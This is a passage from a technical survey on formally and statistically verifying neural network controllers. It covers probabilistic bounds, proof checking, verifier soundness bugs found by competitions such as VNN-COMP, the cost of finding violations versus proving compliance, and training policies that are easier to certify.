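The second stage matters because most random hidden states don't correspond to any real history. On a 4 × 4 navigation grid, sampling without the classifier gave a violation rate of 23.87%. RNN-ProVe gave 1.42% in 0.03 seconds, with a stated margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence. An exact calculation gave 1.44% but took 223 seconds. On a 16 × 16 grid, the exact calculation timed out after 45 minutes, while RNN-ProVe gave 0.79% with a margin of 2.61 points, which allows any rate from zero to 3.4%.

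The margin has three parts: the classifier's measured error, the uncertainty in that measurement and the sampling error. Keeping the sampling error below ε with confidence 1 − δ takes

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

accepted hidden states. For ε = 2% and δ = 0.05%, this is about 10,400. For ε = one in a million, even 95% confidence would take about 1.8 trillion, compared with three million clean runs under the 3/n bound. The margin also can't be smaller than the classifier's own error. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations require very large samples.

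The guarantee also depends on how well the sampled states match those the policy reaches in use. RNN-ProVe gives equal weight to equal volumes of hidden states, although the policy may visit some far more often than others. The classifier learns from histories that occurred in training, so it may reject states that arise only after deployment. The stated margin may also be too small, because the proof measures the classifier's errors as a share of all hidden states, while the reported rates are shares of the accepted ones. On the 4 × 4 grid, the classifier accepted about one in eight states, so its errors could affect the reported rates about eight times as much as the margin allows.

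### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use the ranks of past scores to predict the next one. Suppose we have scores from 99 runs and do one more. If all 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new run has at most a 1% chance of scoring lower than all the others. The chance that 99 runs comply and the next one violates the specification is therefore at most 1%, whatever the policy.

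The 1% is an average over all the samples that might have occurred, so it isn't directly comparable to the 3% that the 3/n bound gives for 99 clean runs. A policy with a violation rate of 3% produces 99 clean runs about 5% of the time, and after such a sample the next run still has a 3% chance of a violation.

The same reasoning can bound the error of a learned plant model. If we measure the model's prediction error on 99 runs, the error on the next run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the fifth-largest measured error. A verifier can widen its predicted states by that amount, and the resulting proof then holds for the next run with at least 95% probability.

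Test runs and later runs are not exchangeable if the conditions change after testing. If we test the running example from starting values between 0 and 0.5, with a limit of 1.22 over five steps, every run complies, however many we make. If the policy then operates from starting values between 0 and 1, it violates the limit in 47% of runs.

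## How can a verdict be checked without trusting the tool?

A verifier is itself a program and can have bugs. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that network verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code. They also point out that a "violated" verdict comes with a counterexample, while a "compliant" verdict usually comes with no evidence.

### Replaying a counterexample

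We can check a counterexample without the verifier by replaying it. The replay should use the deployed code, because the verifier works on its own translation of the network.

A replay may fail because the counterexample is spurious. In the running example, interval bounds allowed a next state of 2, although the true next state never exceeds 1.4. Rounding may also change the result when a run ends very close to the limit.

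The verifier may instead have analysed a different system from the one in the benchmark, as immrax did with the single pendulum. Other tools proved the benchmark's version safe, so a replay on that version should not reproduce the violation immrax reported.

Tools can also read the same specification differently. VNN-LIB, the standard file format for network specifications, had no well-defined syntax in its first version. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers.

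A failed replay removes the evidence for a violation, but it doesn't show that the policy complies. Another input may still break the specification.

### How a competition settles disputes

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests verifiers on networks in isolation. Its organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they need a rule for when verifiers disagree. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the rule in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A reported violation counts as correct only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample.

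A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero.

Tools were supposed to submit both the violating input and the network's output. Some outputs were missing, and others differed from what the organisers got when they ran the network in ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for executing networks. The organisers therefore ignored all submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

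Rounding makes even this check difficult. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance, but such a counterexample may only violate a slightly different specification. In the running example, the state after two steps never exceeds 1.24 for starts between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the start, 1.0001 is also accepted and leads to 1.240004. One tool could then prove compliance while another submits a counterexample, and both would count as right.

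Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain how the organisers changed this. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If the recomputed output misses a limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise other tools for reporting compliance. They also chose a single version of ONNX Runtime for the check, so that anyone can repeat it. The recomputed output is still rounded, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to a limit may be valid on one system and invalid on another.

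### Validated simulations

When the plant changes continuously, replaying a run means solving differential equations. A simulator does this only approximately, so a simulated violation could be a numerical error.

The closed-loop tool CORA guards against this. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it first simulates random runs. If a run violates the specification, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis. To confirm that the run violates a safety limit, CORA must find an enclosure that contains only unsafe states.

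Suppose the limit is 1.22 and the enclosure of a single run at step 2 spans 1.23 to 1.25. The true state then exceeds the limit wherever it lies in the enclosure. If the enclosure spanned 1.21 to 1.25 instead, the true state could be above or below the limit.

These enclosures are usually much tighter than those in a compliance proof because they start from a single point. CORA confirmed a violation for the 12-variable airplane in 6.8 seconds, including the search. JuliaReach uses the same idea. It started from the highest permitted value of every variable and took 1.9 seconds to find a violation within seven control periods. A validated simulation rules out errors in solving the equations, but the equations may still describe the real aircraft poorly.

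### A proof that a simple program can check

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifiers are too complex for anyone to prove their code correct. A verifier can instead write out a proof of each "compliant" verdict for a much simpler program to check, so we have to trust only the checker.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends the network verifier Marabou to produce proofs. Each proof is a tree. Each branching point splits the problem into two cases, one where a certain ReLU neuron is active and one where it is inactive. At the end of each branch, only linear constraints remain, and the proof shows that they contradict each other.

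In the second step of the running example, the state x lies between 0 and 1.2, and we want to prove that the next state stays below 1.25. We assume that the next state is at least 1.25 and split on the neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1), which gives a proof with two leaves.

If the neuron is inactive, x is at most 1 and the next state is 1.2x. This gives two constraints:

- x ≤ 1
- −1.2x ≤ −1.25

Multiplying the first by 1.2 and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −0.05, which is false. So no state in this case reaches 1.25.

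If the neuron is active, the next state is 0.2x + 1, and the constraints are:

- x ≤ 1.2
- −0.2x ≤ −0.25

Multiplying the first by 0.2 and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −0.01, which is also false.

The whole proof consists of the split and two pairs of multipliers, (1.2, 1) and (0.2, 1). Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The verifier has to find them, but the checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the constraints at the top of the tree match the original question and that every split covers both cases.

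Real verifiers derive thousands of intermediate bounds before reaching a contradiction, and storing a proof of each would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues store only two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When a bound improves, the new list replaces the old one. Some deductions about ReLUs don't follow from adding up linear constraints, so the proof records them separately. The checker compares these deductions with a list of permitted rules.

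### How large the proofs are and how long checking takes

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported compliance in 113 of the 180 cases, and the proofs for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 each. Producing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time. Checking them was faster than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that checking took either about a third or about two-thirds as long.

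The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, spread over 16 of the 113 cases. Isac and colleagues passed these leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver whose arithmetic is more reliable. For each leaf, cvc5 confirmed in under 20 seconds that the constraints had no solution. So Marabou's verdicts were right, but some of its multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding.

The proofs did not cover Marabou's preprocessing stage. The experiments also ran with some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods switched off, because those methods couldn't yet produce proofs. The 5.7% may therefore understate the slowdown compared with running Marabou with those methods on.

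Proof size depends mainly on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents algorithms that remove the parts a proof doesn't need. The best one reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88% on average. No such method can make every proof short unless NP equals coNP, because network verification is NP-complete.

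The checker may have bugs too. Marabou's checker is part of the tool, so other researchers wrote a separate one in Imandra, a functional programming language. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains that such languages allow exact calculations and a formal proof that the checker is sound.

### When the deployed network rounds its numbers

Even a correct proof may not apply to the deployed network. Most verifiers treat weights and activations as real numbers, while computers round the result of every operation. Consider the network

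y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for inputs x between 0.6 and 1. In exact arithmetic, y equals x, so a verifier can correctly prove that y is at least 0.6. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart. The computer rounds the sum back down to 16,777,216, and y is 0 for every permitted input.

Training is unlikely to produce such a large bias, but someone could insert one on purpose. Isac and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard on exploiting verified networks through floating-point error. Much smaller errors can matter if an output lies very close to its limit.

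A verifier can allow for rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example, it would then put y between 0 and 2, and the misleading proof would fail. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

### Verifiers that gave wrong answers

Verifiers sometimes report compliance when a counterexample exists. These errors are difficult to catch because, on hard problems, nobody may know a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides networks with deliberately planted counterexamples.

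Many verifiers begin with a quick search for a counterexample, so the planted counterexamples had to be hard to find. Zhou and colleagues trained each network to misclassify chosen inputs but correctly classify any nearby inputs that a search found. They then ran much stronger searches and kept only the counterexamples that those searches missed, which left 206 in 26 small networks.

Three of the four verifiers tested made false claims of compliance. One network with an average-pooling layer, which replaces each small window of values by its average, had nine planted counterexamples. Alpha-beta-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, each reported compliance in all nine cases under one of their settings. Both relied on the same software library, which always moved the window by its own width. This network moved it by a different distance, so both tools analysed a different network from the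 one they were given. Two verifiers may therefore agree because they share a bug. The library's developers have since fixed this one.

The 2023 version of Marabou failed on other networks, including 19 of 20 cases with vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an external solver, but nobody has found the exact cause. The same version had reported compliance on every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP 2023. No other tool found a violation there, and the error was discovered only later.

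A proof checker would reveal the pooling error only if it built its constraints from the original network file. If it used the verifier's translation instead, it would accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

VNN-COMP 2026 included a version of SoundnessBench and 100 networks that encode 3SAT puzzles with known answers, half of them solvable. Across the regular benchmarks, the organisers counted at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool called Agate had 955. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the tool's counterexamples. Replaying the inputs exposed these errors immediately.

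False claims of compliance are harder to expose. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports compliance if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. The competition still awards points for them unless someone produces a valid counterexample. It counted only two of SobolBox's results as incorrect.

The runner-up, vibecheck, had no incorrect results. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. As AI makes complex verifiers quicker to write, proofs that a small program can check become more useful, because their value doesn't depend on who or what wrote the verifier.

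### Separate validators for ordinary software

Software verification already has a system for checking both kinds of verdict. Beyer and Strejček report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* on SV-COMP 2026, a competition that evaluated 61 verifiers and 16 validators for C programs. The verifiers produce witnesses in standard formats, and the validators, which are separate tools, check them. The C validators received 229,118 witnesses from the verifiers and 135 handwritten ones, some with known answers to test the validators themselves.

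A violation witness describes a run that breaks the specification. A correctness witness can contain invariants, so the validator doesn't have to find them. In the running example, the witness for "always |x| at most 1.25" could be the invariant interval from −1.25 to 1.25. In 2026, SV-COMP cut the time limit for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to five.

Even here, evidence of a violation is easier to exchange than evidence of correctness. SV-COMP 2026 supported violation witnesses for every property it tested. It did not support correctness witnesses for several of them, including memory safety and the absence of data races, which are conflicts between parts of a program that use the same memory at the same time.

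Neural network verification has no comparable system yet. A barrier certificate could serve as a correctness witness for a closed loop, since a second tool can check its conditions. The closed-loop competition publishes its tools' code so that others can repeat the results, but a rerun is subject to any bugs that affected the original run. VNN-COMP's organisers have a long-term goal of requiring proofs of compliance.

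## Is finding a violation cheaper than certifying compliance?

Evidence for a verdict can be measured by the computation needed to find it, its length, and the computation needed to check it. In the running example, the two verdicts differ mainly in how much computation it takes to find their evidence. The start x = 1 refutes the bound of 1.22, and the interval from −1.25 to 1.25 proves the bound of 1.25. Both are short and quick to check. But any search that tries the highest permitted start finds the violation immediately, while a learner-verifier loop may never find the interval.

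### Short evidence that is hard to find

A violation can be proved by a single example that ordinary searches almost never find. Consider a policy with 40 inputs between 0 and 1, and a secret pattern of 40 zeros and ones. The policy keeps each input x where the pattern has a 1 and replaces it with 1 − x where the pattern has a 0. It adds the 40 results, subtracts 39 and applies a ReLU. The output is 1 if the inputs match the pattern exactly, and 0 if their distances from the pattern's values add up to 1 or more.

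Suppose the output must never exceed 0.5. The pattern is a 40-bit counterexample, and one evaluation confirms it. But an input violates the specification only if its distances from the pattern, over all 40 coordinates, sum to less than 0.5. A random input does this with probability 0.5⁴⁰/40!, or about 10⁻⁶⁰. Gradient descent on the score doesn't help, because the output is zero for nearly all inputs and the score is therefore flat.

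Someone who can read the weights can find the pattern immediately, since each weight is 1 where the pattern has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0. So the computation needed to find a violation depends on how much of the policy the searcher can see.

### What complexity theory predicts

*Iterated Narrow Networks* points out that, for a single application of a width-4 network, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so deciding compliance is coNP-complete. Every violation therefore has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, but compliance always has such evidence only if NP equals coNP.

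This asymmetry is in the length of the evidence and the computation needed to check it. In the worst case, finding the evidence takes the same amount of computation for either verdict. Suppose a program finds a violation within a known time limit whenever one exists. If it reaches the limit without finding one, the policy complies, so the program is also a complete verifier that runs within the same limit.

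No such time limit exists when the number of steps is unbounded. For closed loops that ReLU networks can describe, a program that checks horizons 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually finds any violation, but runs forever if there is none. No program can confirm compliance for every compliant system, because running it alongside the first would decide an undecidable problem.

Certificates can't close this gap, because for any certificate format that a program can check reliably, some compliant systems have no certificate. No program can confirm compliance for every compliant system. If each one had a certificate, a program could do so by trying all possible certificates in order of length until it found a valid one.

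The asymmetry disappears for problems classified by the memory they need. If we swap the yes and no answers of a program that decides an EXPSPACE problem, it decides the opposite problem with no more memory. EXPSPACE is therefore closed under complement, as is PSPACE. For the transformers whose emptiness problem is EXPSPACE-complete, showing that no violating input exists is as hard as showing that one does. A violating input may also be too long to use. The shortest one for the stacked counter with five address bits has 962 billion symbols.

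| Problem | Evidence of a violation | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, step bound in unary | Always short and quick to check | Short in every case only if NP = coNP |
| ReLU network, step bound in binary | At most exponentially long | At most exponentially long in every case only if NEXP = coNEXP |
| ReLU network, no step bound | Always finite, but with no computable limit on its length | Missing for some compliant systems, whatever the format |
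| Transformer with unique-hard attention, rightmost in a tie | Up to doubly exponentially long | A completed search, which needs exponential memory |

These are worst cases. On a particular system, the time saved by stopping at the first violation depends on how many violations there are. Suppose a model checker visits N states in random order, and b of them violate the specification. It reaches the first violation after (N + 1)/(b + 1) states on average. With 100 million states, that is about 50 million if one state is a violation and about 100,000 if 999 are. Confirming compliance requires checking all 100 million.

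### Times for closed loops

The 2026 closed-loop competition recorded how long each tool took to reach each verdict. The table gives these times in seconds, as reported by Sasaki and colleagues, for the three tools that modelled the controller as acting at fixed intervals.

| Benchmark | Verdict | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Violated | 0.03–0.07 | 0.03–0.20 | 0.0003 |
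| VerticalCAS | Proved | 0.12–0.22 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.001–0.02 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | Violated | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Proved | Unknown after 5.6 | 67 | 825 |
| Airplane | Violated | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Quadrotor | Proved | 33 | 3,466 | Not proved |
| Adaptive cruise control | Proved | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, tanh controller | Proved | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

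VerticalCAS comes closest to a fair comparison because the networks, the plant and the unsafe region are the same in every instance. Only the aircraft's initial climb rate and the rule for the pilot's response change. Each tool found its slowest violation in less time than it took to complete its fastest proof. CORA took 0.05 seconds on average to find a violation and 0.15 seconds to complete a proof. At such short times, fixed overheads could account for part of the difference.

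The gap is much larger for the double pendulum, where CROWN-Reach took 57 times as long to prove compliance as to find the violation, and JuliaReach took about 2,100 times as long. Both tools found the violation with one run from the highest permitted value of every variable. For the proof, CROWN-Reach had to cover 225 pieces of the initial set and JuliaReach 72. The two controllers also have different limits and time steps, so the verdict doesn't account for the whole gap. The "more robust" controller has the stricter specification, which may be why it fails and the other passes.

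Two features of the measurements make proofs look slower than finding violations. CORA simulates random runs first on most benchmarks, so its proof times include a failed search for violations, but its times for violations don't include a failed proof. A tool can also stop as soon as it reaches a violation. JuliaReach needed only seven of the airplane's 20 control periods to find one, but a safety proof has to cover all 20.

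Across benchmarks, run time can depend more on the plant than on whether the tool proves the specification or finds a violation. CORA proved the cruise-control and TORA specifications in less time than it took to find a violation for the airplane or the double pendulum. JuliaReach proved the TORA specification in about a quarter of the time it took to find a violation for the double pendulum.

### Counts for networks in isolation

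VNN-COMP has far more instances, but they concern networks in isolation. The regular track of the 2025 competition had 2,699 instances in 16 benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice, once requiring exact counterexamples and once allowing an error of one millionth. The table uses the second set of scores because it exposed more false claims of compliance. "No verdict" includes instances from benchmarks that a tool didn't enter.

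| Tool | Benchmarks entered | Violated | Proved | Wrong or without a valid counterexample | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 16 | 1,082 | 1,493 | 0 | 124 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 1,055 | 1,370 | 17 | 257 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 1,018 | 1,072 | 2 | 607 |
| CORA | 14 | 946 | 908 | 20 | 825 |
| nnenum | 11 | 786 | 810 | 0 | 1,103 |
| NNV | 15 | 354 | 728 | 19 | 1,598 |

The table leaves out SobolBox, whose "compliant" verdicts are not proofs. NNV also has a conformal method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so some of its 728 verdicts may not be proofs either.

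Four of the other tools came closer to the winner in violations found than in proofs. PyRAT, for example, found 94% as many violations as the winner but only 72% as many proofs. NNV came closer in proofs, with 33% as many violations and 49% as many proofs.

Benchmarks with no unsolved instances allow a better comparison, because the numbers of violated and compliant instances are known. The next table covers five of them. Each entry gives the violations found, then the proofs.

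| Benchmark | Total | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT ReLU, encoded logic puzzles | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 9 | 50, 50 | 35, 9 | 16, 2 |
| Cersyve, safety certificates for controllers | 6, 6 | 6, 4 | 6, 2 | 5, 6 | Not entered | 3, 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 647, 433 | 645, 425 | 647, 331 | 644, 338 | 636, 340 | 176, 172 |
| ACAS Xu, single decisions | 47, 139 | 47, 139 | 46, 139 | 46, 137 | 47, 139 | 39, 71 |
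| MalBeware, malware classifiers | 19, 131 | 19, 127 | 18, 121 | 9, 88 | 12, 125 | 4, 49 |

SAT ReLU gives the strongest support for the idea that finding violations is easier than proving compliance. PyRAT found all 50 violations there but proved only nine of the 50 compliant cases. However, three tools, including the winner, solved all 100 cases, so the difficulty of proving compliance here depends on the method as well as the problem.

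The MalBeware results suggest that violations can be harder to find than proofs. CORA, nnenum and NNV each missed a larger share of the violations than of the proofs. For example, nnenum found 63% of the violations and 95% of the proofs.

Cersyve is the most relevant of the five benchmarks to controllers. In each instance, a verifier must determine whether a neural safety certificate meets its conditions throughout a bounded state space, for control tasks with two to six state variables. The designers combined the plant, the policy and the certificate into one network so that ordinary network verifiers could check them. A violation shows that the certificate is invalid, but not that the policy is unsafe.

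#### Typical times and slow cases

Kaulen and colleagues list the time for every ACAS Xu instance. The times appear to include start-up, which took NeuralSAT about six seconds. NeuralSAT usually needed about six seconds to find a violation and 18 or 19 to prove compliance. But five violations took between 66 and 114 seconds, while only two of its 139 proofs took longer than 22. Its slowest result was a violation, found just within the time limit of about two minutes.

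Nnenum found that violation in 1.2 seconds and alpha-beta-CROWN in 6.6, while PyRAT, NNV and SobolBox failed to find it. So how easy a violation is to find depends partly on where the tool searches first.

### What the counts can't settle

Even a few unsolved instances can reverse a comparison, because their verdicts are unknown. The winner left 124 instances unsolved. If all of them comply, it found every violation and certified 92% of the compliant instances. If all of them are violations, it certified every compliant instance and found 90% of the violations. The totals therefore don't show whether finding violations or certifying compliance was harder for the best tool.

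Benchmark designers also choose which instances to include. For the image benchmark CIFAR-100, they removed the easiest proofs, meaning the instances that a basic version of CROWN could prove. For a benchmark of vision transformers in the competition's extended track, they removed both easy proofs and instances where an attack with 1,000 restarts found a violation. On the 200 instances left, the winner proved 125 and found no violations. The other 75 may include violations that are harder to find than those removed.

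A single benchmark can also dominate the totals. SafeNLP accounted for 647 of the winner's 1,082 violations (60%). Without it, the winner would have 435 violations and 1,060 proofs. The proportion of violations in these tables therefore doesn't indicate how often trained networks fail.

Testing during development has a similar effect, because it finds the common violations first. Suppose that, out of 100 policies, 30 violate their specification in one run in 100, ten violate it in one run in a million, and 60 comply. A test of 1,000 random runs per policy will almost certainly catch all 30 frequent violators and will probably miss all ten rare ones. Someone reading the test records would conclude that finding a violation takes about 100 runs. But in each of the ten violating policies that remain, random testing would take a million runs on average to find a violation.

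All 50 SoundnessBench instances in the 2025 competition contained planted counterexamples that were hard to find. Alpha-beta-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly reported compliance for another 12. CORA found none and wrongly reported compliance for 18.

### When a proof is cheaper

Proving compliance can take much less computation than finding a violation when the system has a simple invariant. Some violations appear only in very long runs. For example, if a recurrent policy's 32-bit memory counts its observations from zero, and the policy misbehaves only when all the bits are 1, its shortest violating run would last 2.7 years at 50 observations a second.

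Now suppose the counter goes up by 2 instead. It stays even, so its last bit is always 0 and the policy never violates the specification. The invariant "the last bit is 0" proves this, and checking it takes one line, because it holds at zero and adding 2 preserves it. A search through runs would continue for years without establishing whether the policy complies.

A short argument can also show that the first policy fails, since a counter that goes up by 1 eventually passes through every value. The run itself takes much more computation, but we need it only if we require evidence that someone can replay.

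The running example behaves the same way on a smaller scale. Lowering the highest permitted start from 0.001 to 0.000001 lengthens the shortest violation of the bound 1.22 from 40 steps to 78. The proof of the bound 1.25 doesn't get longer, because the same interval works for both starting limits.

Proving a bound on a single decision can take just as little computation. For the policy with the secret pattern, interval arithmetic proves in one pass that the output never exceeds 1, since the sum of 40 numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 40. Random search on the same policy would almost certainly never find a violation of a 0.5 limit.

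Methods designed for proof can also be the way to find a rare violation with the least computation. For example, Bak and Tran's backward analysis of ACAS Xu found a collision that random simulation would probably have missed.

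## Can policies be trained to be easier to certify?

A developer can often choose between several policies that do a task about equally well, and some are much easier to verify than others. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers, adjusts a policy to earn more reward, a score summed over the steps of a run. The reward depends only on the states the closed loop visits, but the computation needed for a proof also depends on how far the verifier's enclosures spread beyond those states.

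Suppose a policy has to bring the running example's plant, x' = 1.2x + u, to zero, and the reward at each step is −|x|. Two policies do this equally well:

- u = −0.7x, which gives x' = 0.5x;
- u = −1.7x, which gives x' = −0.5x.

If the next state is 1.2x + u, the policies u = −0.7x and u = −1.7x both halve |x| at every step, so they earn the same reward from every start. But interval arithmetic adds the width of u to the width of 1.2x, so it multiplies the width of the set by 1.9 per step for the first policy and by 2.9 for the second. After five steps, an interval of width 1 has a computed width of about 25 for the first policy and 205 for the second, while the true width is 1/32. Linear bounds would be exact for both policies, but they lose precision on networks with many undecided neurons.

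### The navigation pair

The 2026 closed-loop competition included a benchmark designed to measure this effect. A robot must avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers of the same size, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other trained using sets of states.

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
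|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 135 s, with 640 pieces | Proved in 22 s, with 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | Proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result | Proved in 33 s, with 225 pieces |

CORA took about 180 times as long for the standard controller, which it could verify only by splitting the set repeatedly. As before, immrax's proof is for a controller that reacts continuously. Sasaki and colleagues don't report the two controllers' rewards, so the benchmark shows that both meet the specification but not whether they perform equally well.

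### Training on sets of states

Certified training includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents one version for supervised learning, where each input comes with a correct output. Wendl, Koller and colleagues extended it to controllers in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced the method used for the set-trained navigation controller.

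Their method trains the policy together with a critic, a second network that estimates the total future reward Q of an action. At each training step, it

1. takes a state from a simulated run and forms a zonotope of all observations within a distance ε of it;
2. passes the zonotope through the policy to enclose all the actions the policy might choose;
3. adjusts the policy's weights to increase Q(s, c) − (η/ε)·ln w.

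Here, s is the state, c is the centre of the action set, w is its width, and η sets how much the width matters. If an action has several components, the method adds up the logarithms of their widths. This is the simpler of two versions, as the other also passes sets through the critic.

In the example above, observations within ε of a state give an action set of width 1.4ε for u = −0.7x and 3.4ε for u = −1.7x. The penalty therefore favours −0.7x, the policy that is easier to verify. A larger η might lead to u = −0.4x, which has an even narrower action set but shrinks the state by only 20% per step. With u = −0.1x, the state would grow.

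Wendl and colleagues saw the same trade-off with a simulated quadrotor that moves only up and down. Their most robust controller reached its target more slowly than the others. Across their benchmarks, set-based training allowed proofs for observation errors up to nine times as large as with standard training. Adversarial training, which uses individual bad observations found by an attack, made controllers more resistant to that attack but did not improve the performance CORA could guarantee.

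On the navigation task, ten training episodes took 4.35 seconds with the simpler set-based version and 2.35 seconds with the standard method. Over the 2,000 episodes that Wendl and colleagues used, the difference adds up to about 400 seconds, roughly what CORA saves on one proof. The extra training time is therefore most worthwhile if the developer needs several proofs, or if no proof succeeds without set-based training.

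The same set calculations can also be used to train a certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses them to train and verify a barrier network at the same time.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree policy compares one state variable at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which specifies the action. For the running example's plant, a tree with one threshold might be "if x is above 1, u = −0.3; otherwise u = 0". The action is constant within each leaf's region, so a verifier doesn't have to approximate the policy there.

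Trees are difficult to train by reinforcement learning because a small change to a threshold usually changes no actions, so there is no gradient to guide training. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) therefore trained a network first, then distilled it by training a tree to imitate it. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeatedly runs the current policy, records which action the network would take in each state it reaches, and fits a new tree to all the records so far. It gives more weight to states where the worst action would lose the most reward, such as those where a pole is about to fall.

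VIPER's decision tree for the video game Pong achieved a perfect score with 769 nodes, while an earlier imitation method without VIPER's weights needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues also measured how much the observation at a given state could change before the policy's action changed. This took less than three seconds for the tree. For a network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the five states tested and timed out after an hour at the fifth.

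Bastani and colleagues also proved that the player never loses in a simpler version of Pong, where a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. Checking 40 steps is enough, because the player never loses if the ball always returns to the upper half of the screen within that time. The tree had earned full reward in 50 test runs, but the solver Z3 first found a counterexample in which the paddle oscillated near the edge and missed the ball. They fixed the fault by hand, either by adding a node to the tree or by making the paddle longer, and the proof then succeeded.

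The original network did not fail on this counterexample, so the fault came from the distillation. Likewise, a proof about a distilled tree applies only if the developer deploys that tree. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by converting a ReLU network into an exactly equivalent tree, so the developer can verify the tree and deploy the network. The tree's tests can combine several variables. Verification was up to 21 times faster for a car in a valley and twice as fast for CartPole.

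#### Training trees directly

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains the tree itself. SYMPOL uses the tree's hard thresholds to choose actions, but replaces them with smooth curves when calculating how to change the tree. The critic remains a neural network because it isn't part of the deployed policy.

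SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, while Marton and colleagues put VIPER's at 1,000. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. In most test environments, SYMPOL performed about as well as larger models. But training can be unstable because changing a threshold near the top of the tree can send many states to different leaves. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) states that trees are best suited to environments whose states consist of categories instead of continuous quantities.

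### VESPA: retraining on counterexamples

Even a small tree may violate its specification. VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, uses the verifier's counterexamples to retrain the tree. It starts from a SYMPOL tree and repeats five steps:

1. Cut the current set of states along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece has a single action.
2. Compute where the plant takes each piece, and drop any piece that lies inside another with the same action.
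3. When a piece leaves the safe set, take the part outside and undo its recorded actions one by one to find where it came from.
4. Retrain the tree, starting half of the training runs in these earlier regions and half from the usual initial states.
5. Verify the new tree, and keep it only if the proof gets at least as far as before.

For example, suppose that in the one-threshold tree above, x starts between 0.9 and 1.1 and must stay below 1.19. The threshold splits this interval at 1. One step moves the lower piece to between 1.08 and 1.2, and the upper piece to between 0.9 and 1.02. States from 1.19 to 1.2 violate the limit, and working back one step shows that they come from starting values between about 0.992 and 1. Retraining from those values can help, because choosing u = −0.3 there would avoid the violation.

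At the next step, the threshold again splits the piece that runs from 0.9 to 1.02, so there are three pieces. The number of pieces can keep growing, which increases the memory the proof requires.

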